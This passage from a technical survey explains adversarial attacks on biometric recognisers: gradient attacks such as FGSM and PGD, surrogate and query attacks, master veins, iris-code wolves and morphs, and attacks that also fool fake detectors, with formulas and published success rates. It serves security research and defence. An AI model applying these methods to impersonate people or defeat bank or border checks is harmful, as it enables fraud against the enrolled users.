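Another approach is to train a detector only on genuine images and reject whatever differs from them. The detector needs no examples of fakes, so there is no list of known types for an attacker to avoid. But a classifier trained on only one class can reduce its training error to zero by labelling everything genuine. Chen and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Baweja and colleagues that avoids this problem by generating artificial "negative" points from a bell-shaped distribution in the space of features. The network learns to separate genuine images from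 these points, and the resulting boundary can then be applied to actual fakes.

Such a detector still needs a limit on how far a genuine image may differ from the training images. Genuine images can differ because of an eye disease, a new camera or a cold finger with faint veins, and a limit strict enough to reject a good fake may also reject some of these images.

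## Small image changes that make the recogniser misidentify a person

An adversarial example is usually a real image, often of the attacker's own finger or eye, with its pixels changed by amounts that can be too small to see. The attacker computes the changes from the recognition network or an imitation of it. A physical fake, by contrast, carries a whole pattern, such as a victim's printed iris.

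### Why many tiny changes add up

Consider an invented recogniser that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The image has 224 × 224 pixels, so n is 50,176. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels is 1/255. Some weights are positive and others negative, and their average size is 0.001.

The attacker makes every pixel with a positive weight one grey level brighter and every pixel with a negative weight one level darker. Each change then pushes the score up:

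shift = 50,176 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.20

Each pixel adds only about 0.000004 to the cosine similarity, but together the pixels could raise the stranger's score in the earlier example from 0.44 to 0.64, above the threshold of 0.50.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because most of the contributions cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is 0.001 × √50,176 / 255, or about 0.0009, which is 224 times smaller than the shift from computed changes. A recogniser can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail on an image with much fainter changes that were computed to mislead it.

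A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes to the image it behaves almost like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient has one number per pixel, which is how fast the output rises or falls as that pixel gets brighter. The software that computes gradients to adjust a network's weights during training can also compute them for the pixels.

### FGSM and PGD

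Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, describe most attacks of this kind with one general formula:

maximise D( F(x), F(x + δ) ) while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, δ the change, F the network and D a measure of how far the output has moved. The perturbation budget ε limits the change. In the two attacks below, ε is the most grey levels by which any pixel's value may change.

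The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, makes a single step:

g = ∇ₓ L(x, y)

x′ = clip( x + ε · sign(g) )

In the first line, L is the training loss for the image x and its correct label y, and g is the gradient of that loss. In the second, "sign" replaces each number in g with +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. "Clip" brings any value below 0 or above 255 back into range. To make the network predict a chosen wrong label, the attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

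FGSM assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole step, but it often changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x + r

z = xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) )

xₜ₊₁ = clip( z, to within ε of x )

The first line adds a random change r, within the budget, to each pixel. The second takes a step of size α from the current image xₜ. The third keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. The attacker repeats the last two lines a fixed number of times or until the attack works.

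Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100, with a budget of 4 and a step of 1. The random start might put it at 102. Two steps up bring it to 104. A third would bring it to 105, so the last line returns it to 104. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel moves back down.

Budgets vary widely between studies. *AGVBench* (2026), a benchmark of training methods for vein recognition, uses a budget of only 0.2 grey levels for both attacks. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so saving the altered image would round the change away. A network that fails at this budget is very sensitive, but an attacker would have to feed it the unrounded values directly.

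### Attacking an embedding

These formulas need a label, but a deployed recogniser compares embeddings instead. An attacker can handle this by replacing the loss with the cosine similarity that the system itself uses. Let f(x) be the embedding of image x, and t the victim's template. The middle line of PGD becomes

z = xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ cos( f(xₜ), t ) )

For evasion, the attacker uses their own template as t and subtracts the step.

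The earlier example with three numbers shows what the gradient provides. The template was (2, 1, 2), the stranger's embedding was (2, −2, 1) and their cosine was 0.44. The slopes of the cosine with respect to the stranger's three numbers are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.17. Raising the middle number by 0.1 should raise the cosine by about 0.021, and the exact new cosine is 0.466. The software works backwards through the network to find which pixels raise the middle number, and by how much.

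The attack works on people who enrolled long after training, because it needs only the victim's template. The attacker can take the template from a stolen database, if the system stores templates unencrypted, or compute it from any usable image of the victim.

Whether an attack changes a classifier's label is also a poor guide to whether it will beat a verification threshold. Suppose an altered image has a cosine of 0.60 with its owner's direction and 0.61 with someone else's. A classifier names the wrong person, but a verification system with a threshold of 0.50 still accepts the owner, so the evasion fails. An attempted impersonation can likewise fail if the victim's label comes first with a cosine of only 0.30, which is too low to open the victim's account.

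An evasion attack with FGSM fails if the attacker takes t from the same image they will alter. The cosine then starts at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow. PGD avoids this because its random start moves the image off the maximum. Using a different image of the same finger for t also solves the problem.

*ABRobOcular*, a benchmark for recognition from the eye region, tested five white-box attacks, including FGSM and PGD. The attacks succeeded against verification about 40% to 50% of the time on average. White-box attacks usually succeed more often when they can change the image more, so this average depends on how much change was allowed as well as on the recognisers. The images also include skin and eyelids, whereas an iris recogniser uses only the ring around the pupil.

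### Iris codes through a surrogate

An iris code seems harder to attack this way because of its rounding step. Suppose a Gabor filter's response is 0.030, which the software stores as a 1. Brightening a pixel slightly may raise the response to 0.031, but the bit is still 1. The bit's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the bit flips.

*Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems* (Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues, 2019) alters the iris image rather than the code computed from it. An attacker with access to the code could flip bits directly, but arbitrary changes may produce a code that no iris could have, because the bits are correlated. They are correlated because neighbouring parts of an iris resemble each other and the filters overlap. To attack the image, Soleymani and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the software that produces the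 code, then computed the attack on that network.

Their target was OSIRIS, an open-source iris recognition program with six Gabor filters. It turns an unwrapped iris of 64 × 512 pixels into a code of 384 × 512 bits, nearly 200,000 in all. The surrogate was an auto-encoder, a network that squeezes an image through progressively smaller layers and then expands it again. Its input was the unwrapped iris and the mask that marks hidden parts, and training reduced the difference between its output and the real code:

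loss = ‖ real code − surrogate's code ‖

Soleymani and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 pairs of irises and masks, and its error rate was below 2%. It outputs values between 0 and 1 before rounding. A small change to a pixel might therefore move a value from 0.52 to 0.53, which again gives the attacker a gradient to use.

An attacker could also get a gradient without a surrogate model. Gabor filters are fixed arithmetic, so an attacker who knows them could keep them and replace only the rounding with a smooth curve. A surrogate is more useful when the attacker can run the software on many images but doesn't know how it works inside.

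#### Evasion and impersonation

The attack repeats the FGSM step, moving each pixel by a fixed amount every time. For evasion, it increases the difference between the altered code and the original. It ignores bits that have already flipped, so later steps target the rest, and it stops when more than 32% of the bits differ. Soleymani and colleagues chose this threshold because it gives a false match rate of about 0.0001%. For impersonation, the attack moves the code towards another person's and stops when 25% of the bits differ, well within the same threshold.

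In a test on a different collection, with 3,040 images of 231 people, the attack changed each image in steps of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. With up to 50 steps, 57.3% of evasion attempts and 49.5% of impersonation attempts succeeded. With up to 100 steps, the rates were 98.1% and 95.3%, and with up to 200, both reached 100%.

These figures apply when the system compares the whole code and the attacker knows this. In two other versions, the system compared only 1,024 bits at randomly chosen positions. The attacker knew the positions in one version but not in the other, which Soleymani and colleagues call black-box. They report the effort that successful black-box attacks took, but no success rates. The table gives the average number of steps, at a step size of 0.001, and the most that a pixel's value could have changed in that many steps.

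| Bits compared | Steps for evasion | Largest change, in grey levels | Steps for impersonation | Largest change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole code | 27 | 7 | 50 | 13 |
| 1,024 known positions | 27 | 7 | 77 | 20 |
| 1,024 unknown positions | 46 | 12 | 80 | 20 |

Impersonation took more steps than evasion in every version, although it requires flipping fewer bits. Two different eyes already agree on about half their bits, so an impersonator has to flip about a quarter of the code to reach a distance of 0.25, while an evader has to flip about a third. But the evader can flip whichever bits are easiest, whereas the impersonator has to choose among the bits that disagree and avoid changing those that already match.

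Hiding the positions made the attack harder but did not prevent it. By Soleymani and colleagues' measure of overall change, evasion required about five times as much change as when the positions were known, and impersonation about twice as much. This is a mild black-box test, because the attacker still has a surrogate trained on the target's own codes.

The success rates do not establish how often OSIRIS itself would have accepted the altered images because, according to the description of the experiment, the surrogate produced their codes. The surrogate's error rate of under 2% applies to ordinary irises, whereas the attack looks for changes that strongly affect the surrogate's output, and these may affect OSIRIS differently. The results still show that rounding alone doesn't protect an iris code. Soleymani and colleagues call their examples "physical", but they altered the unwrapped rectangle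 and did not photograph anything.

### Networks that generate the attack

FGSM and PGD compute a new alteration for each image. An attacker can instead train a second network, called a generator, to produce altered images in a single pass. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) calls this a semi-white-box attack. The attacker needs the target model only while training the generator.

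Yang, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling visual and identity features for adversarial palm-vein image attack*, applied the idea to palm veins, in what they believe was the first study of its kind. Their generator tries to separate the features that determine how a palm-vein image looks from those that identify the person. It then rebuilds the image with the appearance largely preserved and the identity removed. Two losses pull in different directions during training. In simplified form,

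loss = difference in appearance + λ · cos( f(x′), f(x) )

where x′ is the generated image and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second falls as the embedding moves away from its owner's.

Yang and colleagues report that an attack that removes identity from palm-vein images worked on three databases, in both white-box and black-box tests. Removing an identity helps an attacker evade recognition, but the same method may not be able to give an image a particular victim's identity. The results also may not apply to finger images, which cover a smaller area and contain fewer veins.

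The most recent iris results come from a Virginia Tech master's thesis, *Biometric Leakage from Generative Models and Adversarial Iris Swapping* (Michalak, 2025). Michalak trained a generator to put a victim's iris into an image of the attacker's eye. This changes the image far more than a budget of a few grey levels would allow, and the attacker needs at least one good image of the victim's iris. That image could come from a generative model trained on a few people's irises, since Michalak found that such a model could reproduce them closely enough to pass recognition software.

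The swapped irises fooled a neural recogniser almost every time when the test images came from the same collection as the training images. On other collections the success rate was at most about 70%. The same images rarely fooled a conventional matcher that compares codes by Hamming distance and was not used to train the generator, possibly because the generator learned to reproduce the features the neural recogniser responds to but not the fine texture that determines the bits of the code. But on one of the collections the conventional matcher had an equal error rate of 26.88% without any attack, so it is a poor measure of security.

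### Attacks without access to the model

#### Transfer

Adversarial examples computed on a surrogate model often work on the target model too, because networks trained for the same task on similar images tend to rely on some of the same features.

The linear example shows roughly how similar the surrogate must be to the target. Suppose the target's weights all have magnitude 0.001, and the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for 60% of the pixels. Changes to those pixels raise the target's score and changes to the other 40% lower it, so the net effect is 20% of the full shift. That is about 0.04 for a change of one grey level, or 0.16 for four. Even a mediocre surrogate can therefore be enough if the attacker may change the image a little more.

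Many refinements of FGSM are designed to keep the attack from relying on peculiarities of the surrogate. One adds momentum, so that each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones and a single odd gradient matters less. Others calculate the gradient on resized, padded or dimmed copies of the image, or smooth the gradient across neighbouring pixels. A change that works on all these copies is more likely to work on another network.

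A surrogate does not need to have the same design as its target. Nguyen, Le and colleagues used a neural surrogate to attack a hand-designed finger-vein recogniser, although they wanted images that each match many people.

#### Queries

If the target returns its similarity score, the attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing inside the network. The simplest method brightens one pixel by a small amount h and measures the effect:

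slope ≈ ( new score − old score ) / h

Estimating a single gradient one pixel at a time would take more than 50,000 queries for an image with 50,176 pixels. Practical attacks change many pixels at once in random patterns and combine the patterns that raise the score. Evolutionary attacks similarly generate a group of altered images, keep the best and vary them again.

The HopSkipJump attack uses only the system's decision to accept or refuse. It starts from an image that already produces the decision the attacker wants, however different it looks, and moves it towards the original until the decision is about to change. It finds this boundary in a few queries by repeatedly halving the distance between the two images. The attack then tries many slight variations, uses the resulting decisions to estimate which way the boundary faces, takes a step and repeats the process. Hemis and colleagues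 report its use in testing VeinGuard, a defence for vein classifiers.

To impersonate someone with HopSkipJump, an attacker must start with an image that the system already accepts as the victim. An attacker who has such an image and can inject it can already gain access. HopSkipJump would only make the image look more like the attacker's own finger, which hardly matters at an unattended terminal where nobody sees it. A starting image for evasion is easy to find, since an image of almost any other finger will work.

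Query attacks also take time. At one attempt every five seconds, 10,000 attempts take about 14 hours, so these attacks are practical only where the system doesn't limit attempts.

### The 2025 face recognition challenge

Much of the detailed evidence on black-box attacks comes from face recognition. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which the organisers attacked the submitted recognisers without using them to prepare the attacks. They instead computed the altered images on ArcFace, a public face recogniser trained with the angular margin loss described earlier.

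The hidden test set contained good-quality portraits similar to those in visa applications. The organisers made 44,000 evasion attempts with four methods and 220,000 impersonation attempts with two. SI-FGSM calculates gradients on several scaled copies of the image, and PI-FGSM concentrates the changes in small patches. Of the other two methods, neither of which needs a model, one draws a grid of black lines over the face and the other alters the most significant bit of pixel values, which can change a pixel by 128 grey levels.

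The table gives the attack success rates for the best entry from each of the three teams. The first row is the equal error rate without any attack.

| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, no attack | 4.11% | 12.90% | 39.24% |
| Evasion, black grid | 71.09% | 73.15% | 53.83% |
| Evasion, most significant bit | 81.75% | 99.95% | 94.98% |
| Evasion, PI-FGSM | 40.63% | 27.57% | 41.15% |
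| Evasion, SI-FGSM | 14.00% | 20.81% | 41.30% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.84% | 13.87% | 46.82% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.10% | 10.86% | 47.08% |

The two crude methods did the most damage, but they make large changes to the image. An operator would notice a black grid across a face, and a simple quality check might reject it. The gradient attacks are better evidence of transfer. PI-FGSM let an impostor through in 13.87% to 19.84% of attempts against the two better recognisers.

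Team-Roma's 6.10% is the lowest figure, and the attack may account for only about two percentage points of it. If the team set its threshold at the equal error rate, its recogniser would have accepted about 4% of ordinary impostors anyway. SaeidUCC's figures are a poor measure of the attacks, because its recogniser was already wrong in almost four out of ten comparisons. All three teams had also built in defences, so an unprotected recogniser might have done worse. Team-Roma blurred the images, Gradient Ascent cleaned them with a restoration network, and SaeidUCC trained on adversarial examples.

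Tremoço and colleagues conclude that evasion was consistently easier than impersonation. On the two attacks used for both purposes, evasion succeeded about twice as often as impersonation for Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent, but slightly less often for SaeidUCC.

In a separate part of the competition, teams had to tell altered images from clean ones. The winner, BioLab, missed 0.19% of the altered images and flagged 3.47% of the clean ones. Its network learned to recognise each of the ten attack types in the training data, then added up the scores for each type. The black grid was the hardest attack to detect. One entry classified every image as clean. The organisers did not design their images to get past a detector, so the good results apply to attackers who ignore it.

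### Getting the altered image into the system

All the attacks above produce an image file. To use it, the attacker has to inject it into the system after the sensor, or turn it into a physical object that still fools the recogniser when the sensor captures it.

Injection also makes simpler attacks possible. Someone with a good picture of the victim's iris can replay it unchanged. An adversarial example is more useful to an attacker who has only a stolen template, because the template supplies the target t and an image of the attacker's own finger can serve as the starting point. It also suits an evader, who wants the image to keep looking like a normal eye. Because small changes leave most of the original image intact, an adversarial example may also pass a fake detector that would reject a cruder forgery. Developers have therefore looked for defences. *MsMemoryGAN* (2024), for example,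 reconstructs palm-vein images to remove the changes.

A physical attack is much harder. Camera noise is a minor obstacle. In the linear example, random noise of four grey levels per pixel would shift the score by only about 0.004, compared with 0.20 for the attack. Blur weakens the attack more. If the attack makes one pixel a level brighter and its neighbour a level darker, an optical system that averages the two removes both changes. Moving the pattern by one pixel can be just as damaging, because each change is then multiplied by the wrong pixel's weight. Such shifts arise because the finger never lies in quite the same place, the pupil changes size, and the software rescales the image before the network receives it.

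Attackers can allow for this by optimising the average result over many simulated captures:

maximise the average over T of cos( f( T(x + δ) ), t )

Each T is a random combination of blur, rotation, shift and brightness. The image change has to work for most of these combinations, which favours coarse, strong patterns that are easier to see than fine ones. *AdvFaceGAN* (2025) reports that inconspicuous digital attacks on face recognition often fail in the physical world, while the accessories used in physical attacks tend to look unnatural.

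Instead of making small changes, an attacker can use a patch, which covers a limited area but can alter it as much as necessary. *CAAP* (2026) takes the capture process into account when designing patches to attack palmprint recognisers, and notes that there is still little research on physically robust attacks of this kind. For irises, Ogino (2024), in *Outsmarting Biometric Imposters*, included a real camera in the optimisation and found that the resulting patterns also worked in a second capture set-up.

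An attacker who puts a pattern on the skin faces another obstacle with finger-vein sensors, which typically record light that has passed through the finger. The pattern can block some of that light but can add hardly any, and about half of the changes in a typical FGSM pattern make pixels brighter. The attacker would have to leave out those changes or darken the rest of the finger to produce the same contrast.

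## Images built to match several people at once

The impersonation attacks described so far aim at one person, whose template or image the attacker already has. An attacker who has neither can look for an image that matches many people and try it on any account.

### Wolf samples and master veins

A wolf sample is any input, whether or not it comes from a human being, that a system falsely accepts as several different people. In *Wolf Attack Probability* (2007), Une, Otsuka and Imai proposed measuring this risk by the highest chance of a false match that an attacker can get with one wolf sample. For one fingerprint matcher, they put this chance at 2⁻²¹, about one in two million, whereas Ratha and colleagues had arrived at 2⁻⁸⁰. They also analysed a finger-vein matching algorithm and found a "universal wolf", an input that matches every template at any threshold.

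A master vein is a wolf sample that also looks like a vein image. Nguyen, Le and colleagues focused on master veins because a quality check or fake detector could easily reject a wolf sample that looks nothing like veins. Such a sample also tends to exploit a flaw in one matcher, so it may not work on another.

### Evolving a vein pattern

The first method needs a program that can generate many different vein images. Nguyen, Le and colleagues built one from two kinds of neural network. A β-variational auto-encoder compresses each training image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Each number tends to control a different feature of the image, which makes the vectors easy to search, but the rebuilt images are blurry. A generative adversarial network called WGAN-GP trains a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish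 generated images from real ones. This can produce sharper images, but on the small vein collection it produced nothing that looked like veins.

The combined method trains the auto-encoder first. It then sharpens the veins by retraining only the last three convolutional layers of the decoder against the second network.

The attacker then searches for a latent vector whose image matches many people, a procedure called latent variable evolution:

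1. The program picks 18 random latent vectors.
2. The decoder turns each one into a vein image.
3. The matcher compares each image with every image in the training collection, and the program averages the similarity scores.
4. An evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, uses the averages to choose 18 new vectors, and the cycle repeats.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the image with the best average.

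For a vein image V and a collection of N images D₁ to D_N, the score is

score(V) = ( match(V, D₁) + … + match(V, D_N) ) / N

The search needs only the matcher's scores, so it also works on hand-designed matchers that have no gradient. But it aims for the highest average score, which does not always match the most people. With five templates and a threshold of 0.50, an image that scores 0.45 against all five matches nobody, while an image that scores 0.60 against three and 0.10 against two matches three people. The search ranks the first image higher because its average is 0.45 and the second image's is only 0.40.

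Nguyen, Le and colleagues ran the search on a hand-designed recogniser by Miura and colleagues, which traces the veins and measures how well two tracings overlap, and the FAR rose to about 70%. It stayed near zero on a recogniser that adds ResNeXt-50, a large convolutional network.

### Aiming at several labels

Nguyen, Le and colleagues designed the second method, the k-label attack, for neural recognisers. It is a variant of PGD that uses the network's training configuration, in which the network outputs a probability for each label. The attack targets k labels instead of one and gives each a target probability of 1/k.

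Take a network with five labels and choose the first, third and fourth. The target is then

y = (0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0)

and the loss that the attack drives down is

loss = −( y₁ log p₁ + … + y₅ log p₅ )

where p₁ to p₅ are the network's probabilities. Suppose the starting image gives (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05). The loss is 1.89. If the attack made the network almost certain of the first label, with probabilities of (0.98, 0.005, 0.005, 0.005, 0.005), the loss would rise to 3.54. If it spread the probability as (0.32, 0.02, 0.32, 0.32, 0.02), the loss would fall to 1.14, close to the minimum of 1.10. The attack therefore favours an image that resembles all three fingers equally.

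Each step changes the image as follows:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ − α · (K ∗ g) · M )

The gradient g and step size α are as in PGD. The filter K smooths the gradient, and the mask M confines the changes to the finger. Without the filter, the changes looked like tiny dots, which are easy to destroy. Nguyen, Le and colleagues chose a Gaussian blur for K and stopped after 100 steps. At 200 steps the image was noisy, and at 500 the veins had almost disappeared.

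The attack targets k labels, where k is 5% of the total, which would be 24 if each of the 480 training fingers had its own label. The attacker can pick these labels at random or take the ones to which the network already gives the highest probability. The starting image can be a real vein image or, to combine the two methods, a master vein from the evolutionary search.

### Results on two collections

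Nguyen, Le and colleagues built the images using 80 people from SDUMLA-HMT, then tested them on the other 26 and on the whole of VERA. The table gives the FAR when each recogniser compares complete vein images.

| Image presented | Miura, SDUMLA-HMT | ResNeXt-50, SDUMLA-HMT | Miura, VERA | ResNeXt-50, VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary impostor's vein | 8.98% | 2.25% | 3.13% | 8.22% |
| WGAN-GP image that does not look like veins | 94.21% | 1.92% | 43.86% | 0.18% |
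| Evolved master vein | 71.84% | 6.07% | 19.54% | 0.54% |
| Real vein, k-label attack | 49.52% | 3.69% | 3.57% | 0.20% |
| Evolved vein, k-label attack, random labels | 88.79% | 3.35% | 47.73% | 0.42% |
| Evolved vein, k-label attack, likeliest labels | 80.41% | 5.32% | 26.34% | 0.82% |

The images that do not look like veins exceeded 90% on Miura's system before any search. Nguyen, Le and colleagues suggest that the designers of its matching algorithm considered only inputs that look like veins. In a simplified case, if a matcher measured only how much of the template's veins the new image covers, an image that was "vein" everywhere would match everyone perfectly.

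The highest false acceptance rate for ResNeXt-50, 6.07%, came from a vein image evolved against Miura's system, although evolving one directly against ResNeXt-50 had failed. The increase from 2.25% is small but could matter to a thief with many stolen bank cards, who would need about 16 cards on average instead of 44 if each card were an independent try. The test set covers only 26 people, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Two smaller networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Large, reached at most 5.86% and 3.47%.

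On VERA, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time against any of the three networks, while ordinary impostors using their own fingers were accepted 7% to 8% of the time. The low attack rate is weak evidence of security, because the networks had trained on SDUMLA-HMT and recognised VERA's fingers poorly. A bank would have to retrain them on images like its customers', and an attacker with similar images could then build master veins for the retrained networks.

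The results for Miura's system depend on conditions that favour the attacker. The injected images did not have to pass a fake detector or quality check. On SDUMLA-HMT, the system also accepted about one in eleven ordinary impostors, which is too many for a bank. Nguyen, Le and colleagues give no results for a stricter threshold, which might lower the 88.79% considerably.

A stricter threshold may not be enough, though, since the universal wolf worked at any threshold. An attacker also does not always need to inject the image. In an earlier experiment, an artificial wolf presented to an experimental finger-vein system succeeded more than half the time at a threshold where the equal error rate was 1.6%. Nguyen, Le and colleagues add that cash machines already use hand-designed recognisers, that few varieties exist, and that replacing them is expensive.

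### Why the neural recognisers resisted, and what they remain exposed to

Nguyen, Le and colleagues think that ResNeXt-50's size and its angular margin loss may have kept its embeddings from forming dense clusters. Geometry supports this explanation, because an image can match more people only where their templates are closer together. If the enrolled templates are all at right angles to one another, the squares of an embedding's cosines with them cannot add up to more than 1. At a threshold of 0.50, each match adds at least 0.25 to that sum, so no image can match more than four people. If every pair of templates instead had a cosine of 0.20, the average for strangers in the earlier example, the limit would be 16.

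This limit does not protect an individual from a targeted attack. However far apart training spreads the templates, an embedding can still have a cosine of 1 with a single template, so the PGD attack on a stolen template remains possible. The master-vein experiments did not test this attack, because the attacker had no templates from the test set. Nguyen, Le and colleagues leave attacks on the cosine to future work. A low FAR against master veins therefore does not imply a low success rate for attacks on a chosen customer.

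### Mixed iris codes

Wolf samples also exist for iris codes. In *Alpha-wolves and Alpha-mammals* (2024), Banerjee, Jain and colleagues selected the codes that matched the most strangers in a collection and combined them bit by bit. The most effective rule was usually XOR, which writes a 1 where two codes differ and a 0 where they agree. In the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi's collection of 224 people, one combined code matched 71 of them at a threshold meant to give a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.001%.

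These people had also supplied the codes for the mixture, which makes the result look better. Banerjee and colleagues also tested a collection of 1,000 people, using one group to supply the codes and another for testing. The best mixture matched 9.5% of the test group at the same threshold, though ordinary recognition on that collection was poor.

The mask that marks hidden parts of the iris may also have helped the mixtures match. In the Delhi collection, about 85% of the bits in ordinary codes could be compared, but only 6% to 14% of those in the XOR mixtures. Chance matches are much more common when few bits are compared. The probability that two random codes have a Hamming distance of 0.32 or lower is less than one in a hundred million with 250 independent bits, but about one in twenty with 25. Refusing to compare codes with too few visible bits might therefore block many of these mixtures.

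### Iris morphing

A morph blends the irises of two people into one image or code that matches both. Unlike a wolf sample, it does not need to match anyone else.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with iris codes. A morph can keep the bits on which the two people's codes agree, about half, and take half of the others from each person, so it differs from each original code in about a quarter of its bits. That is within the usual threshold of 0.32, but a new photograph of the same eye also flips some bits. If it flips a share e of them at random, the distance becomes

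HD = 0.25 × (1 − e) + 0.75 × e = 0.25 + 0.5e

The morph then works only if e is below 0.14 for both people.

Where two iris-codes disagree on a bit, a morph of them can take either value at random. *On the Feasibility of Creating Morphed Iris-Codes* (Rathgeb and Busch, 2017) improves on this by taking the bit estimated to be less likely to flip. Bits in the middle of a run of identical bits tend to be more stable than those at the edges, so a run of five gets stability scores of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the morph takes the bit with the higher score.

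Morphing every possible pair of 198 left eyes produced 19,503 images, which were tested against other images of the same eyes. An attack counted as a success only if the morph matched both people. With one of two methods of computing the iris code, 88.11% of attacks succeeded at a false accept rate of 0.01%, 51.19% at 0.001%, and 7.45% at a Hamming distance threshold of 0.32. Two conspirators could improve their chances by first checking that their iris codes are unusually similar.

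Tapia, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Are Morphed Periocular Iris Images a Threat to Iris Recognition?*, blended photographs of the eye region instead of codes. Their method, which they first described in *On the Feasibility of Creating Iris Periocular Morphed Images* (2024), adapts a technique for faces. The software marks 36 points around each pupil and 36 around the outer edge of each iris, adds the four corners of the image, and divides the image into triangles between these points. It stretches both images until their triangles coincide, then averages the pixels:

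morph = 0.5 × first image + 0.5 × second image

Tapia and colleagues paired eyes either at random or by similar pupil size. Their recogniser was a neural network trained with the triplet loss. They used two image collections, one from Notre Dame and one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The 2024 version concludes that more than 90% of the morphs can defeat recognition on both collections. Its detailed figures come from thresholds labelled with FARs of 1% to 10%, at least 10,000 times the rate that Rathgeb and Busch give for a Hamming distance of 0.32. Each figure is the share of morphs that match both people plus the recogniser's false rejection rate. For Notre Dame eyes with similar pupils, this sum is 102.61% at a FAR of 10% and 136.23% at 1%. Subtracting the false rejections leaves match rates of 95.15% and 99.74%. The 1% threshold is stricter and cannot let more morphs through, so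 some of these figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

Banerjee and colleagues offer some further support, reporting that more than 90% of Sharma and Ross's attacks succeeded in 2021, when they blended images of left and right eyes. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that image morphs can work. Their success rate at strict thresholds remains uncertain.

### Why enrolment is the point of risk

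A morph does the most damage when it becomes the stored template. *Is Your Biometric System Robust to Morphing Attacks?* (Gomez-Barrero, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2017) describes a wanted criminal who enters a country on an authentic passport. An accomplice with a clean record applies for the passport and enrols the morph, which then matches both people. At the border, each presents a real, living eye, so a detector for fake eyes does not flag them, and the recogniser correctly matches each eye to the template. Only a check at enrolment, or a later check of the template itself, can reveal the fraud.

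An iris morph is harder to enrol than a face morph where applicants can submit their own face photograph, because an iris camera normally records the eye on the spot. Rathgeb and Busch consider two routes. An attacker with access to the database can replace a legitimate user's stored code with a morph of that code and the attacker's own, and the user will notice nothing. Without that access, the accomplice has to show the morph to the enrolment camera as a physical fake. A printed contact lens might make this possible even if an official is watching. Neither Rathgeb and Busch nor Tapia and colleagues tested such a fake.

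Software can also look for traces of blending in the enrolment image. Tapia and colleagues trained a detector on the image's frequency content, and BioLab's *Iris Single-image Morph Attack Detection* lists its results on 720 genuine images and two sets of 1,200 morphs, one made from random pairs and the other from pairs with similar pupils. With the threshold set to miss at most 10% of morphs, the detector wrongly flagged 1.85% of genuine images for random pairs and 0.05% for pairs with similar pupils. With the limit lowered to 1%, the rates rose to 29.85% and 5.13%. Tapia and colleagues conclude that pairs with similar pupils are harder to detect, although the error rates listed here are lower for those pairs.

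Researchers writing in 2024 knew of no real attack with an iris morph and expected existing methods for detecting fake irises to catch one. There is some reason to doubt that expectation, because detecting morphed irises was among the tasks that remained difficult in the 2025 LivDet-Iris competition.

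## Attacks that fool the fake detector

A physical fake succeeds only if the recogniser matches it to the victim and the presentation attack detector classifies it as a real finger or eye. A printed adversarial pattern that fools the recogniser is therefore useless if the detector rejects the print. But most detectors are now neural networks too, so an attacker can also compute changes that mislead them.

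### Two scores to raise at once

Let G(x) be the detector's score, which is higher for images that look genuine. With f(x) for the embedding and t for the victim's template, as before, the attacker looks for a change δ that raises both scores:

maximise cos( f(x + δ), t ) + λ · G(x + δ) while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The number λ sets the weight of the detector's score in the total. An attack succeeds only if each score passes its own threshold, so a high total is not enough. If both thresholds are 0.50, an attack with scores of 0.60 and 0.60 succeeds, but one with scores of 0.90 and 0.30 fails, although both pairs add up to 1.20.

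The two aims conflict when brightening a pixel raises one score and lowers the other. In an invented four-pixel image, brightening each pixel in turn by one grey level changes the match score by 0.03, 0.02, −0.01 and −0.02, and the detector's score by −0.04, 0.01, −0.03 and 0.01. The attacker may move each pixel one level up or down.

| Aim of the step | Change in match score | Change in detector's score |
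|---|---|---|
| Match only | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Detector only | −0.02 | +0.09 |
| Both, with λ = 1 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

A step computed to attack one network slightly weakens the attack on the other, and a joint step achieves only a quarter of the possible gain in the match score.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, built a joint attack for faces and tried to reduce this conflict. Their method also drives down a third quantity:

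mismatch = ‖ ∇L₁(x′) − ∇L₂(x′) ‖

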